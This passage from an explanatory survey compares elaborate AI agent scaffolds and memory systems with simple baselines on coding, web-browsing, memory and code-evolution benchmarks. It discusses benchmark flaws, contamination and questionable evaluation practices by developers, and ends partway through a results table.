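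With Claude Opus 4, Aider solved 70.7% of the exercises. The agent OpenHands had solved only 52.3% after two test runs but reached 95.4% by the end. Aider was ahead of both agents after two test runs with seven of the eight models. The exception was GPT-5, with which OpenHands scored 88.5% and Aider 86.0%. Counting test runs is somewhat unfair to agents, which may run a test early to see how it fails. Still, a large part of their final advantage could come from being able to test more often. Dai and colleagues didn't include a script that also gets dozens of test runs, which would settle the question. Agents have clearly replaced scripts at the top of the rankings, but these studies don't show how many points the freedom to choose actions adds with a recent model.

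### A command line and a loop

If the best systems are now agents, the natural baseline for an elaborate agent is a very simple agent. The usual choice is mini-SWE-agent, a simplified successor to SWE-agent whose only tool is a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits a patch. Dai and colleagues describe it as about 100 lines of Python, but Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the software at about 9,000 lines, so the smaller figure must refer only to its core.

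SWE-bench's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to compare models, and their Verified leaderboard now shows those results by default. The testing company Vals AI also compares models with mini-SWE-agent. The top three scores on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated in September, are 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all in mini-SWE-agent. For two slightly older models, the page also has results in commercial agents.

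| Model | Agent | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name that Chen and colleagues tested on HumanEval. The minimal agent scored higher on accuracy in every pairing, but the commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, cost less and finished in about a quarter of the time. Their scores might rise if they worked for longer, so the results can't show which agent is better at equal cost.

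METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found a similar result using time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR normally runs models in its own general-purpose scaffolds, and some readers suspected that this made the models look weaker than they are. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5, and neither commercial agent appeared to do better.

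The scaffold still matters. According to *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI also runs models in a simple loop, with a command line and two editing tools. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores rose significantly. A simple agent can be a weak baseline too if its limits are too tight or its environment is broken.

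Scaffolds with similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the success rates were within 8 points of one another, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from noise. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### The proposed Agent Complexity Law

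Dai and colleagues think results like these follow a general pattern in which the performance gap between simple and elaborate agents shrinks as models improve, until it is negligible. They call this the Agent Complexity Law, and they measure complexity by the number of tools an agent has and the number of instruction tokens it loads before starting work.

Lita, an agent built to test the law, has a few general tools for editing, searching, running commands and planning. A smaller version has only the command line. The study compared both with mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified.

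| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Lita | Lita, command line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6% | 39.6% | 35.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 55.2% |

The mini-SWE-agent column supports the law best. The agent's gap with OpenHands narrows from 9 points with GPT-4.1 to almost nothing with Claude Opus 4. But the gap is again 9 points with Qwen3-Coder 480B, which scored 64.6% in OpenHands, nearly as high as the last two models. Lita's gap stays at 5 or 6 points across all three Claude models, and the command-line version falls further behind from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.

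Dai and colleagues attribute some of OpenHands' lead to hints about SWE-bench in its instructions. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the gap would stop shrinking. They also divide each gap by the elaborate agent's score, which exaggerates the trend. A constant gap of 5 points would be reported as 25% when that score is 20%, and as 7% when it is 70%.

In the main results on Polyglot, Lita appears to match or beat OpenHands with almost every model, usually at a lower cost. But for four of the eight models, the scores listed for Lita are identical to those of a variant in a later table, either the command-line version or one with a different editing format. With those four models, the default version scored only 0.5 to 1.8 points below OpenHands, so it was still about as good. But choosing the best of several versions for each model gives Lita an advantage that OpenHands didn't have.

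The law's general direction is plausible, and more recent results from Vals AI and METR fit it, but calling it a law is premature. Strong models score above 94% on Polyglot with nearly any agent scaffold, so their scores would differ little even if the scaffold matters on harder work.

### Dropping old output or summarising it

A more precise way to test whether a scaffold's complexity helps is to replace one part with something simpler. An obvious candidate is the part that manages the conversation as it grows during a long run. Some agents, including OpenHands, have a language model summarise the older part of the conversation. The simple alternative is to delete the output of old commands.

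*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared deletion with summarization in SWE-agent on all of SWE-bench Verified. Tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The deletion method kept the output of the last ten turns and replaced older output with a short note that lines had been omitted, leaving all the model's earlier reasoning and commands in place. The summary method waited until 31 turns had built up, then condensed the oldest 21 and kept the last ten in full.

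| Model | Keep everything | Delete old output | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

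Each entry gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. Deleting was the cheapest method in four of the five setups, and roughly halved the cost in all but one. Its success rate was within a point or so of the summary method's in four setups and 5 points higher in the other. The summary method's extra calls therefore brought no visible advantage.

Part of the reason is that producing the summaries accounts for up to 7% of the total cost. Agents with summaries also tended to run longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with deletion. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the model to stop.

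The last row of the table shows that both methods can hurt performance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, deletion lowered the success rate by 4 points and summaries lowered it by 9, and both losses were statistically significant. Deletion also needed tuning. On 50 tasks in OpenHands, keeping ten turns of output worked badly, and deletion matched summaries only after the researchers increased the window to 58 turns. They think OpenHands needed the larger window because it keeps failed attempts at a command in the conversation, while SWE-agent removes them. Testing only the ten-turn setting would have made summaries look clearly better.

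Lindenbauer and colleagues then combined the methods, deleting old output as they went and summarising only very long runs. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the combination cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summaries alone, but it lost this advantage when its settings were badly chosen. These results apply to software repair, where tools produce pages of text. An agent whose tools return one line at a time would gain much less from deleting old output.

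### Specialised agents with the same model

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, compared specialised security-testing agents with an ordinary coding agent. They ran the standard Codex agent, with no security-specific additions, on the XBOW benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, twice with each of three models.

Codex solved an average of 67.3% of the challenges with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result is higher than the 91% that the developers of PentestGPT V2, a specialised system, had reported with Claude Opus 4.5. Because the plain agent used a newer model than the elaborate one, the comparison doesn't show whether the elaborate design helped. The spending limit per challenge also rose with each model, from $0.75 to $5.00, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for no more than $0.75 each.

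The specialised systems still scored higher than Codex when both used the same model. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points more than Codex. PentestGPT V2 scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, a lead of 5.2 points.

MAPTA's lead is more convincing than PentestGPT V2's. MAPTA cost an average of $0.21 per challenge, compared with $0.27 for Codex, so a larger budget doesn't explain its lead. Chance probably doesn't explain it either. Codex solved 70 challenges in both of its GPT-5 runs, but 22 challenges changed outcome between them. With that much variation, two runs' totals would typically differ by four or five, and MAPTA was ahead by ten. PentestGPT V2's lead of about five challenges could easily be chance.

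Codex's pass@2 was 77.9% with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly above both specialised systems. But two runs cost twice as much, so these scores don't cancel MAPTA's advantage for the money. Dhakal and colleagues also took the specialised systems' scores from their developers' papers and had to repair about 40 of the test applications, so Codex and the specialised systems may not have been tested on exactly the same benchmark.

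The choice of plain agent mattered more than any of this. With GPT-5, two other general coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, averaged 53.4% and 50.0%. Against Pi, MAPTA's lead would have been 27 points, almost three times its lead over Codex. Dhakal and colleagues chose Codex because it was the strongest of the three, a choice that a developer hoping to show a large gain has no incentive to make. When they added security instructions to Codex's prompt, its score fell in every run.

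### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Most of the gains in this field are on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Mostly, the tests rejected correct work because they required details that the issue didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so any patch that gives the function another name fails. *UTBoost* had already documented the opposite problem, wrong patches that pass.

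The other reason was contamination, meaning the models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the task about Django usernames when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning referred to a later version of Django that had introduced a setting the hidden tests required.

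Together, the two problems make it hard to believe that the highest scores measure skill. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Some of these may have been easier than the reviewers thought, and a good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. The other likely explanation is that the model had memorized solutions.

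A gain from one model to the next is therefore weak evidence of better programming, especially near the top of the scale, because the newer model may have seen more of the answers in training. Contamination is less of a problem for a gain from a new scaffold if the baseline used the same model, since both agents then rely on a model trained on the same data. But it can still hide real differences between scaffolds. A model that has memorized where the fix goes needs little help finding it, so a minimal agent may score closer to an elaborate one on SWE-bench Verified than it would on unfamiliar code. This is a reason for caution about the Agent Complexity Law and mini-SWE-agent's wins over commercial agents.

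Even without contamination, passing the benchmark's tests does not guarantee that a patch is useful. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, after an adjustment for how often they rejected the original human fixes.

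OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on the tasks that pass. OpenAI has not released its task-by-task judgements for either benchmark, so other researchers can't use them to check which earlier gains remain when only the sound tasks are counted.

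## Plain search and retrieval against web and memory agents

On SWE-bench, keyword retrieval was a weak baseline because a model that had found the right file still had to fix the bug. Many web and memory tasks consist mostly of finding the right text, so a program that only searches can do well on them. Several published gains look much smaller when compared with such a program's results.

### Solving half of WebVoyager with Google

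A web agent operates a browser. It gets the current page as text or a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking a link or filling in a form, and gets the resulting page. WebVoyager, the most widely used test of these agents on live websites, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates of 80% to 91%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tried a much simpler agent. It writes a Google query, clicks on a result and looks for the answer there, without using the site's menus, filters or forms. Human graders judged that it solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from the 15 sites.

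Many WebVoyager tasks need little navigation, perhaps because a language model generated a lot of them. One is to find the current world record in the men's 100 metres. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, reviewed all 643 tasks by hand and estimated that about 15% have answers that a model can probably give from memory or that a simple search would return. WebVoyager also lets agents leave the site where a task starts, so they may use Google.

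The search agent's score shows that about half the tasks don't require the ability to navigate a website, but not that other agents lack this ability. It makes a score of 89% on WebVoyager less impressive but can't explain all of it. The search agent solves 51 of every 100 tasks, so an agent that really solves 89 must solve at least 38 of the other 49, or 78%.

Some of the rest comes from how developers chose and graded the tasks. The developers of Browser Use, the agent with the 89% score, skipped 55 tasks that they called impossible, although Akkil and colleagues found that many were merely difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would lower the score to 81%. The developers also used an automatic grader and rechecked only the runs it had not marked as successes, which corrects errors that lower the score but leaves those that raise it. Another developer, Skyvern, made some tasks easier,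 for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original task required five.

### Online-Mind2Web and an older agent

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to test agents on more varied and realistic tasks. They started from Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks written by crowdworkers, and found that 47% of a sample of 650 were invalid or had outdated solutions. The new benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 live sites: 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots.

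At least two people graded each run, and a third settled disagreements. The agents began on the right website and were told not to use Google.

| Agent | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | GPT-4o | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | GPT-4o | 28.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% |
| Operator | OpenAI's own | 61.3% |

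Three newer agents scored below SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. They trailed by only two, five and eight tasks out of 300, so the results don't show that they were worse, but they don't show a clear improvement either. The comparison is cleanest for Browser Use and Agent-E, whose newer scaffolds made no measurable improvement when run with the same version of GPT-4o as SeeAct and the same limit of 25 steps. A higher step limit might have helped them on the hardest tasks, which take a person at least 11 steps.

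Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator did much better, but their runs could also be longer. Claude could take 50 steps, and Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. The table can't show how much of the improvement came from longer runs rather than better models.

The Google-only agent solved 22 of 100 tasks sampled from the new benchmark, including almost half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones. The agents built on GPT-4o scored only 6 to 9 points higher, though they might have done better if they had also been allowed to use Google.

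Agent-E's results suggest that the change of tasks lowered its score more than stricter grading did. Its developers graded all 643 WebVoyager tasks by hand and reported 73.2%, so a lenient automatic grader can't explain the drop to 28.0% on the new tasks.

### Operator's 87% and 68.6%

OpenAI reported that Operator solved 87% of WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues changed several things at once when they tested Operator on their own revision of the benchmark, and in March 2026 they published a score of 68.6%.

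| | OpenAI's result | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87% | 68.6% |
| Tasks | WebVoyager with an unknown number removed | 535, with some easy tasks replaced by harder ones |
| Website | The benchmark allows any site | The agent must use the named site |
| Dates | Unknown | Set a fixed number of days ahead |
| Graders | Unknown | Two people with written criteria |
| Bot checks and outages | Unknown | A person may help with bot checks, and the agent may retry after outside failures |

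Harder tasks and the ban on switching sites could account for much of the 18-point gap, so it does not measure how far OpenAI overstated Operator's ability. Help with bot checks would have narrowed the gap by raising the lower score. Separating these effects would require running both protocols on the same tasks. Akkil and colleagues have a stake in the result, because most of them work for Emergence AI, which developed the rival Agent-E. But their protocol is public, so other researchers can check the result, and their two graders agreed on 95.9% of the verdicts.

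Operator dates from January 2025, and newer agents are probably much better. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (June 2026) tested agents on ten kinds of site, including mail, calendars, shopping and housing. On average, Anthropic's computer-use agent succeeded 85% of the time and OpenAI's 83%, compared with 37% for the smaller agent UI-TARS. OpenAI's agent was weakest on housing, at 67%. These figures are not directly comparable with Operator's 61.3% because the tasks differ. A search engine can't change a calendar, so the Google-only agent would probably do much worse on some of these sites than it did on WebVoyager.

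Automatic grading has also improved. Xue and colleagues' grader agreed with people on about 86% of Online-Mind2Web runs. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97% agreement for a newer grader that also uses the requests a web page sends. That result covers runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, but stronger agents may be harder to grade. Xue and colleagues' grader was less accurate on the longer runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator.

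### Policies written for WebArena

Agents can also do well on a web benchmark if their developers know its sites in advance. In 2024, the top agent on WebArena, the benchmark of replica websites, was STeP. It scored 35.8%, more than double the GPT-4 agent's score in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written instructions, called policies, for particular kinds of subtask on those sites. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a policy for finding a user's profile on the Reddit replica by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address.

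This is a legitimate design for known tasks. A company automating returns on its own website already knows the site and the procedure, so it has no reason to pay a model to rediscover them for every customer. For such a company, the 35.8% result was a useful indication of what prepared instructions could achieve.

The same score was a misleading measure of general ability. STeP would have had no policies for an unfamiliar site, and even a new address format could have broken its policy for profiles. The leaderboard ranked it alongside agents that had no such policies. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark should hold back whatever an agent is supposed to generalise to, so a general web agent should be tested on sites its developers haven't seen.

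### How a memory system works

A language model has no access to earlier conversations unless a program puts information from them in the prompt. A memory system is the part of the scaffold that selects what to save and what to add to later prompts.

Suppose a user mentions in March that she has moved to York, and asks in June for a dentist nearby. In a system like Mem0, a model reads the March conversation and writes short facts, such as "lives in York". It compares them with the facts already stored and decides whether to add, update or delete any. The system stores each fact with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In June, it computes an embedding of her request, finds the stored facts with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the prompt.

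Other systems organise the material differently. Zep keeps a graph of facts and the times at which they held. Letta grew out of MemGPT, in which the model itself moves text between its prompt and outside storage. MemMachine keeps the original messages and indexes every sentence (Wang, Yu and colleagues, *MemMachine*, 2026). When a sentence matches a question, the system retrieves the whole message, along with the one before and the two after.

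Two simple baselines test whether a memory system is worthwhile. The full-history baseline puts every past message in the prompt. If this gives better answers than the memory system, the system has lost or failed to retrieve something the model could have used. Plain retrieval cuts the old messages into passages and adds the passages most similar to the question to the prompt. If this does as well as the memory system, extracting and organising facts has not improved accuracy.

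### Both baselines with the same model

Most comparisons use LoCoMo or LongMemEval. LoCoMo has ten long conversations between two people. Researchers usually score 1,540 of its questions, some of which require combining several remarks or working out dates. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. In its usual version, each question has its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens.

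In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) ran both baselines and several memory systems on both benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. Leto is their own system. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens of history or memory in the prompt.

| System | LoCoMo | Tokens | LongMemEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4.6% | 0 | 6.4% | 0 |
| Full history | 74.4% | 27,834 | 51.6% | 111,569 |
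| Plain retrieval | 74.6% | 1,999 | 66.4% | 9,813 |
| Mem0 | 67.9% | 745 | 69.2% | 1,113 |
| Hindsight | 65.1% | 608 | 70.0% | 701 |
| Letta | 51.4% | 55 | 36.6% | 86 |
| Zep | 41.4% | 479 | 48.0% | 2,039 |
| Leto | 71.8% | 1,192 | 73.2% | 1,185 |

On LoCoMo, both baselines beat every memory system, including Leto. Plain retrieval matched the accuracy of using the full history with 7% of the tokens. The memory systems used even fewer tokens, so they could still be useful where prompt length matters more than a few points of accuracy.

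The results on LongMemEval are more favourable to memory systems. The model did badly when given the full history, although it always contained the evidence, and three memory systems beat plain retrieval. Mem0's lead of 2.8 points is only 14 questions, but Leto's lead of 6.8 points is harder to dismiss. Leto and plain retrieval both found the conversation with the evidence for at least 98% of the questions. When they did, the model answered correctly 75% of the time with Leto and 67% with plain retrieval. Leto's advantage therefore seems to come from surrounding the evidence with less irrelevant text rather than from finding it more often.

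The model without any memory serves as the do-nothing baseline for these benchmarks. It passed 32 LongMemEval questions. Thirty of them ask about things that never came up in the conversations, so the correct response is to say that the information isn't there.

Full history also beat Mem0 on LoCoMo in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), scoring 84.2% to Mem0's 80.3% with the same answering model. Mem0 was better on questions about time, scoring 82.2% to 72.6%, so its extracted facts helped with some questions.

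The *MemMachine* paper cites the original LoCoMo study to claim that memory systems outperform giving the model the full history, even when the history fits in the prompt. But in the paper's own results with GPT-5-mini, the full history scored 91.7% and MemMachine 90.5%. On EpBench, which tests memory for events in long stories, MemMachine beat the full history by 21 points with GPT-4o-mini but lost by 4 with GPT-5-mini. MemMachine's score hardly changed between the two models, while the full-history score rose from 50.1% to 77.5%. A memory system's gain over the full history may therefore partly reflect an older model's difficulty with long prompts.

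### The vendors' dispute over LoCoMo

Mem0, Zep and Letta are commercial products, and in 2025 their makers argued publicly over the LoCoMo benchmark. In April, Mem0's developers published a comparison in which Mem0 scored 66.9%, a version of it with a graph 68.4%, Zep 66.0% and OpenAI's built-in memory 52.9%. They advertised a 26% improvement over OpenAI. In the same comparison, a model given the full conversation history scored 72.9%, higher than both versions of Mem0, though the developers stressed that Mem0 was faster and used far fewer tokens.

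Zep replied in May that Mem0 had set up Zep incorrectly, for example in how it recorded message times, and put its own score at 84%. Mem0 objected that Zep had counted correct answers to a category of questions that the score was supposed to exclude. Mem0 recalculated Zep's score as 58.4%, while Zep revised its own figure to 75.1%. In August, Letta reported 74.0% for an agent that kept the conversations in ordinary files and searched them. Each of these figures is a vendor's claim about its own product or a competitor's.

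Later research hasn't settled who was right. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects LoCoMo scores from earlier papers, including the papers that introduced the memory systems Nemori and EverMemOS. The table adds Chen and Paracha's results. All the scores use GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

| Who ran the test | Full history | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | Zep |
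|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's developers | 72.9% | 61.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Nemori's developers | 72.3% | 30.2% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| EverMemOS's developers | – | – | 61.0% | 81.1% |
| Chen and Paracha | 74.4% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 41.4% |

Zep's score varies by 40 points and plain retrieval's by 44, while the full-history score varies by only about 2. This is probably partly because the full history has almost no settings to get wrong, whereas a retrieval system requires choices about passage length, number of passages and ranking. A vendor that reports a large gain over plain retrieval may therefore have beaten only a badly configured version of it. Readers can also check the full-history score, because an unusual value suggests a different prompt or grader.

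Bao and colleagues also noticed that Mem0's published scores for the four question types don't match its overall score. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, they average 62.1%, not 66.9%. The average is exactly the published 66.88% if three labels are mixed up, with the score labelled "open-domain" belonging to the 841 single-hop questions, "single-hop" to the 282 multi-hop questions and "multi-hop" to the 96 open-domain questions. The overall score is therefore probably right, but comparisons by question type that copy Mem0's labels are probably wrong.

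*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites a Penfield Labs audit that found errors in about 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers. The audit also found that the lenient grading model used for Mem0's and Zep's reported scores accepts up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Because of the errors in the reference answers, a perfect system might score only about 94% with a strict grader. The best published scores are already around that level, so small differences between them are weak evidence of differences in memory.

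### A stronger retrieval baseline

Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that several had used weak forms of retrieval, with passages that were too long or too few, or with no second ranking step. Their own version splits the history into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, with no model extracting or rewriting anything, and finds the 128 whose embeddings are closest to the question. A second model then reads the question together with each passage, scores its relevance, and keeps the best 15.

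This baseline scored highest among the memory systems in six of seven settings, which covered four benchmarks with one or two answering models each. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 89.1%, compared with 88.1% for MemMachine. On LongMemEval with GPT-4.1-mini, it led by 0.13 points, less than one question out of 500. Its largest lead, 5.5 points, was on MemoryAgentBench, which also tests learning from examples and resolving conflicting information. Bao and colleagues took many of the competing scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval from other papers, so the close results there are best read as ties.

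A tie is still a poor result for an elaborate memory system, and other experiments show that some parts of such systems can lower scores. Updates and deletions made up only 4.4% of Mem0's decisions about what to store on LoCoMo. When Bao and colleagues disabled both, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. When they added fact extraction to their own baseline on MemoryAgentBench, its score dropped from 48.3% to 28.7%. Scores fell for all four abilities that the benchmark measures. Learning from examples fell the most, by 32 points, possibly because the extracted facts no longer preserved usable examples. Resolving conflicting information fell by 25 points.

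*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) also leaves the old conversations unchanged, but lets an agent run successive keyword searches over them. With GPT-4o-mini, this agent averaged 58.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the best structured memory system. This is evidence against building a memory in advance, but not against using agents, because the model still chose what to search for next.

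Some comparisons favour memory systems. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both baselines on LoCoMo with three models. With GPT-5 nano, the full history scored 38.4 and plain retrieval 38.9, while all five memory systems scored between 43 and 50, with the paper's own system, xMemory, scoring highest. But the paper's plain retrieval had no second ranking step, and answers were scored by word overlap with the reference, which can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Bao and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1-mini, Nemori beat plain retrieval on word overlap by 53.4 to 49.6, but a grading model marked 90.9% of the retrieval answers correct and 79.4% of Nemori's.

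### Tasks on which the simple baselines fail

Retrieval depends on the question resembling the evidence, so it struggles when a relevant remark looks unrelated to the question. PrefEval tests this with conversations in which a user states a preference, moves on to other topics, and later makes a request without mentioning the preference. For example, a user might say that she uses a wheelchair and later ask for a hotel.

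In Chen and Paracha's test with GPT-4o-mini, plain retrieval led to a suitable answer 13.1% of the time. Giving the model the full history led to one only 3.3% of the time, although the history always contained the user's preference. Two memory systems, Hindsight and Leto, reached 44.2% and 60.5%. Leto keeps a short profile of the user and adds it to every prompt, whether or not the profile resembles the request.

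These gains are too large to be explained by a slightly better retrieval setup, and they are good evidence that a memory system can help. But when the model was given the full history, it had the user's preferences in its context and overlooked them. An instruction to look for those preferences before answering might fix some of these failures without a memory system, and would be a stronger baseline. Memory systems also don't always help, since Zep scored 9.4%, lower than plain retrieval.

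Retrieval also struggles when one change affects other facts. On MEME's questions about such cascades, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 48% correctly with the full history, 4% with Bao and colleagues' retrieval baseline, and 9% with the best memory system. Given exactly the evidence it needed, it answered 82% correctly. The model could therefore work out most of the consequences, but neither retrieval nor the memory systems supplied all the steps. Across all MEME tasks, the same model scored 18 points higher with the full history than with the best memory system, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 8 points lower with the full history than with its best memory system.

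### When the history no longer fits

The full-history baseline can be run only when the history fits in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. LoCoMo's conversations fit easily, but LongMemEval's 115,000 tokens come close to GPT-4o-mini's 128,000-token limit. On MemoryAgentBench, Bao and colleagues could not report a full-history score for either of their models because some inputs were too long.

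Cost can rule out the full-history baseline sooner, since the model has to process the whole history again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found retrieval much cheaper than long prompts on NovelQA, a set of questions about novels. But a memory system can also be expensive, because it also uses a model to build the memory. *AtomMem* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted all the tokens used by different systems on LoCoMo. Retrieval from the raw dialogue used 0.8 million, and Mem0 used 55 million. Putting the full history in the prompt for all 1,540 questions would take about 43 million at Chen and Paracha's average length.

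Mem0 used more tokens than retrieval in that study, but it was also more accurate, scoring 78% against 57% on single-hop questions. The retrieval baseline returned only ten items and used a small embedding model. A stronger version might have closed much of the gap with far fewer than 55 million tokens.

Building the memory also takes time. Bao and colleagues fed a conversation of almost a million tokens into six systems. Their retrieval baseline was ready in 20 minutes, while the fastest memory system took more than three hours and the slowest took 27 hours. Many models can't run the full-history baseline on histories this long, so a properly configured retrieval baseline matters even more.

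## Simple search in automated research

Some tasks, such as packing circles tightly or building an accurate classifier, have better and worse answers rather than a single correct one. Agents for these tasks write programs, score them and use the results to write more programs. Developers have made this search increasingly elaborate, and several studies from 2026 compare it with much simpler versions. The simple versions usually perform nearly as well, especially when they can build on earlier attempts.

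### How code evolution works

One popular test problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In code evolution, a language model writes a program that outputs 26 centres and radii. A scoring program checks the packing and adds up the radii. The system stores the program with its score, picks a stored program, and asks the model to improve it. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and returns the best program.

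The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improved a series of mathematical records in 2025 but is not open to outside researchers. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from Sakana AI, is an open-source alternative. It keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. When it picks a program to modify, it favours those with high scores and few descendants. If a new program is too similar to an existing one, a language model judges whether it is different enough to be worth running. The system also switches among several models according to how much their edits have helped, and periodically adds a summary of successful ideas to the prompt.

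Lange and colleagues reported that ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with only 150 programs.

### Two baselines without selection

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve against two much simpler searches. One of them, independent sampling, repeatedly samples programs and keeps the one with the best score.

Conditioned sampling starts with 20 independent programs. For each program in the next generation, the prompt also contains three programs from the previous generation, with their scores. The search picks these three at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. After ten generations, it starts again from nothing. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings of its own, conditioned sampling has three, and independent sampling has none.

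The researchers had little reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad. Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. The researchers also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive with the baselines.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 of model calls per problem on nine problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little mathematical advice. The last column of the table shows conditioned sampling.

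| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
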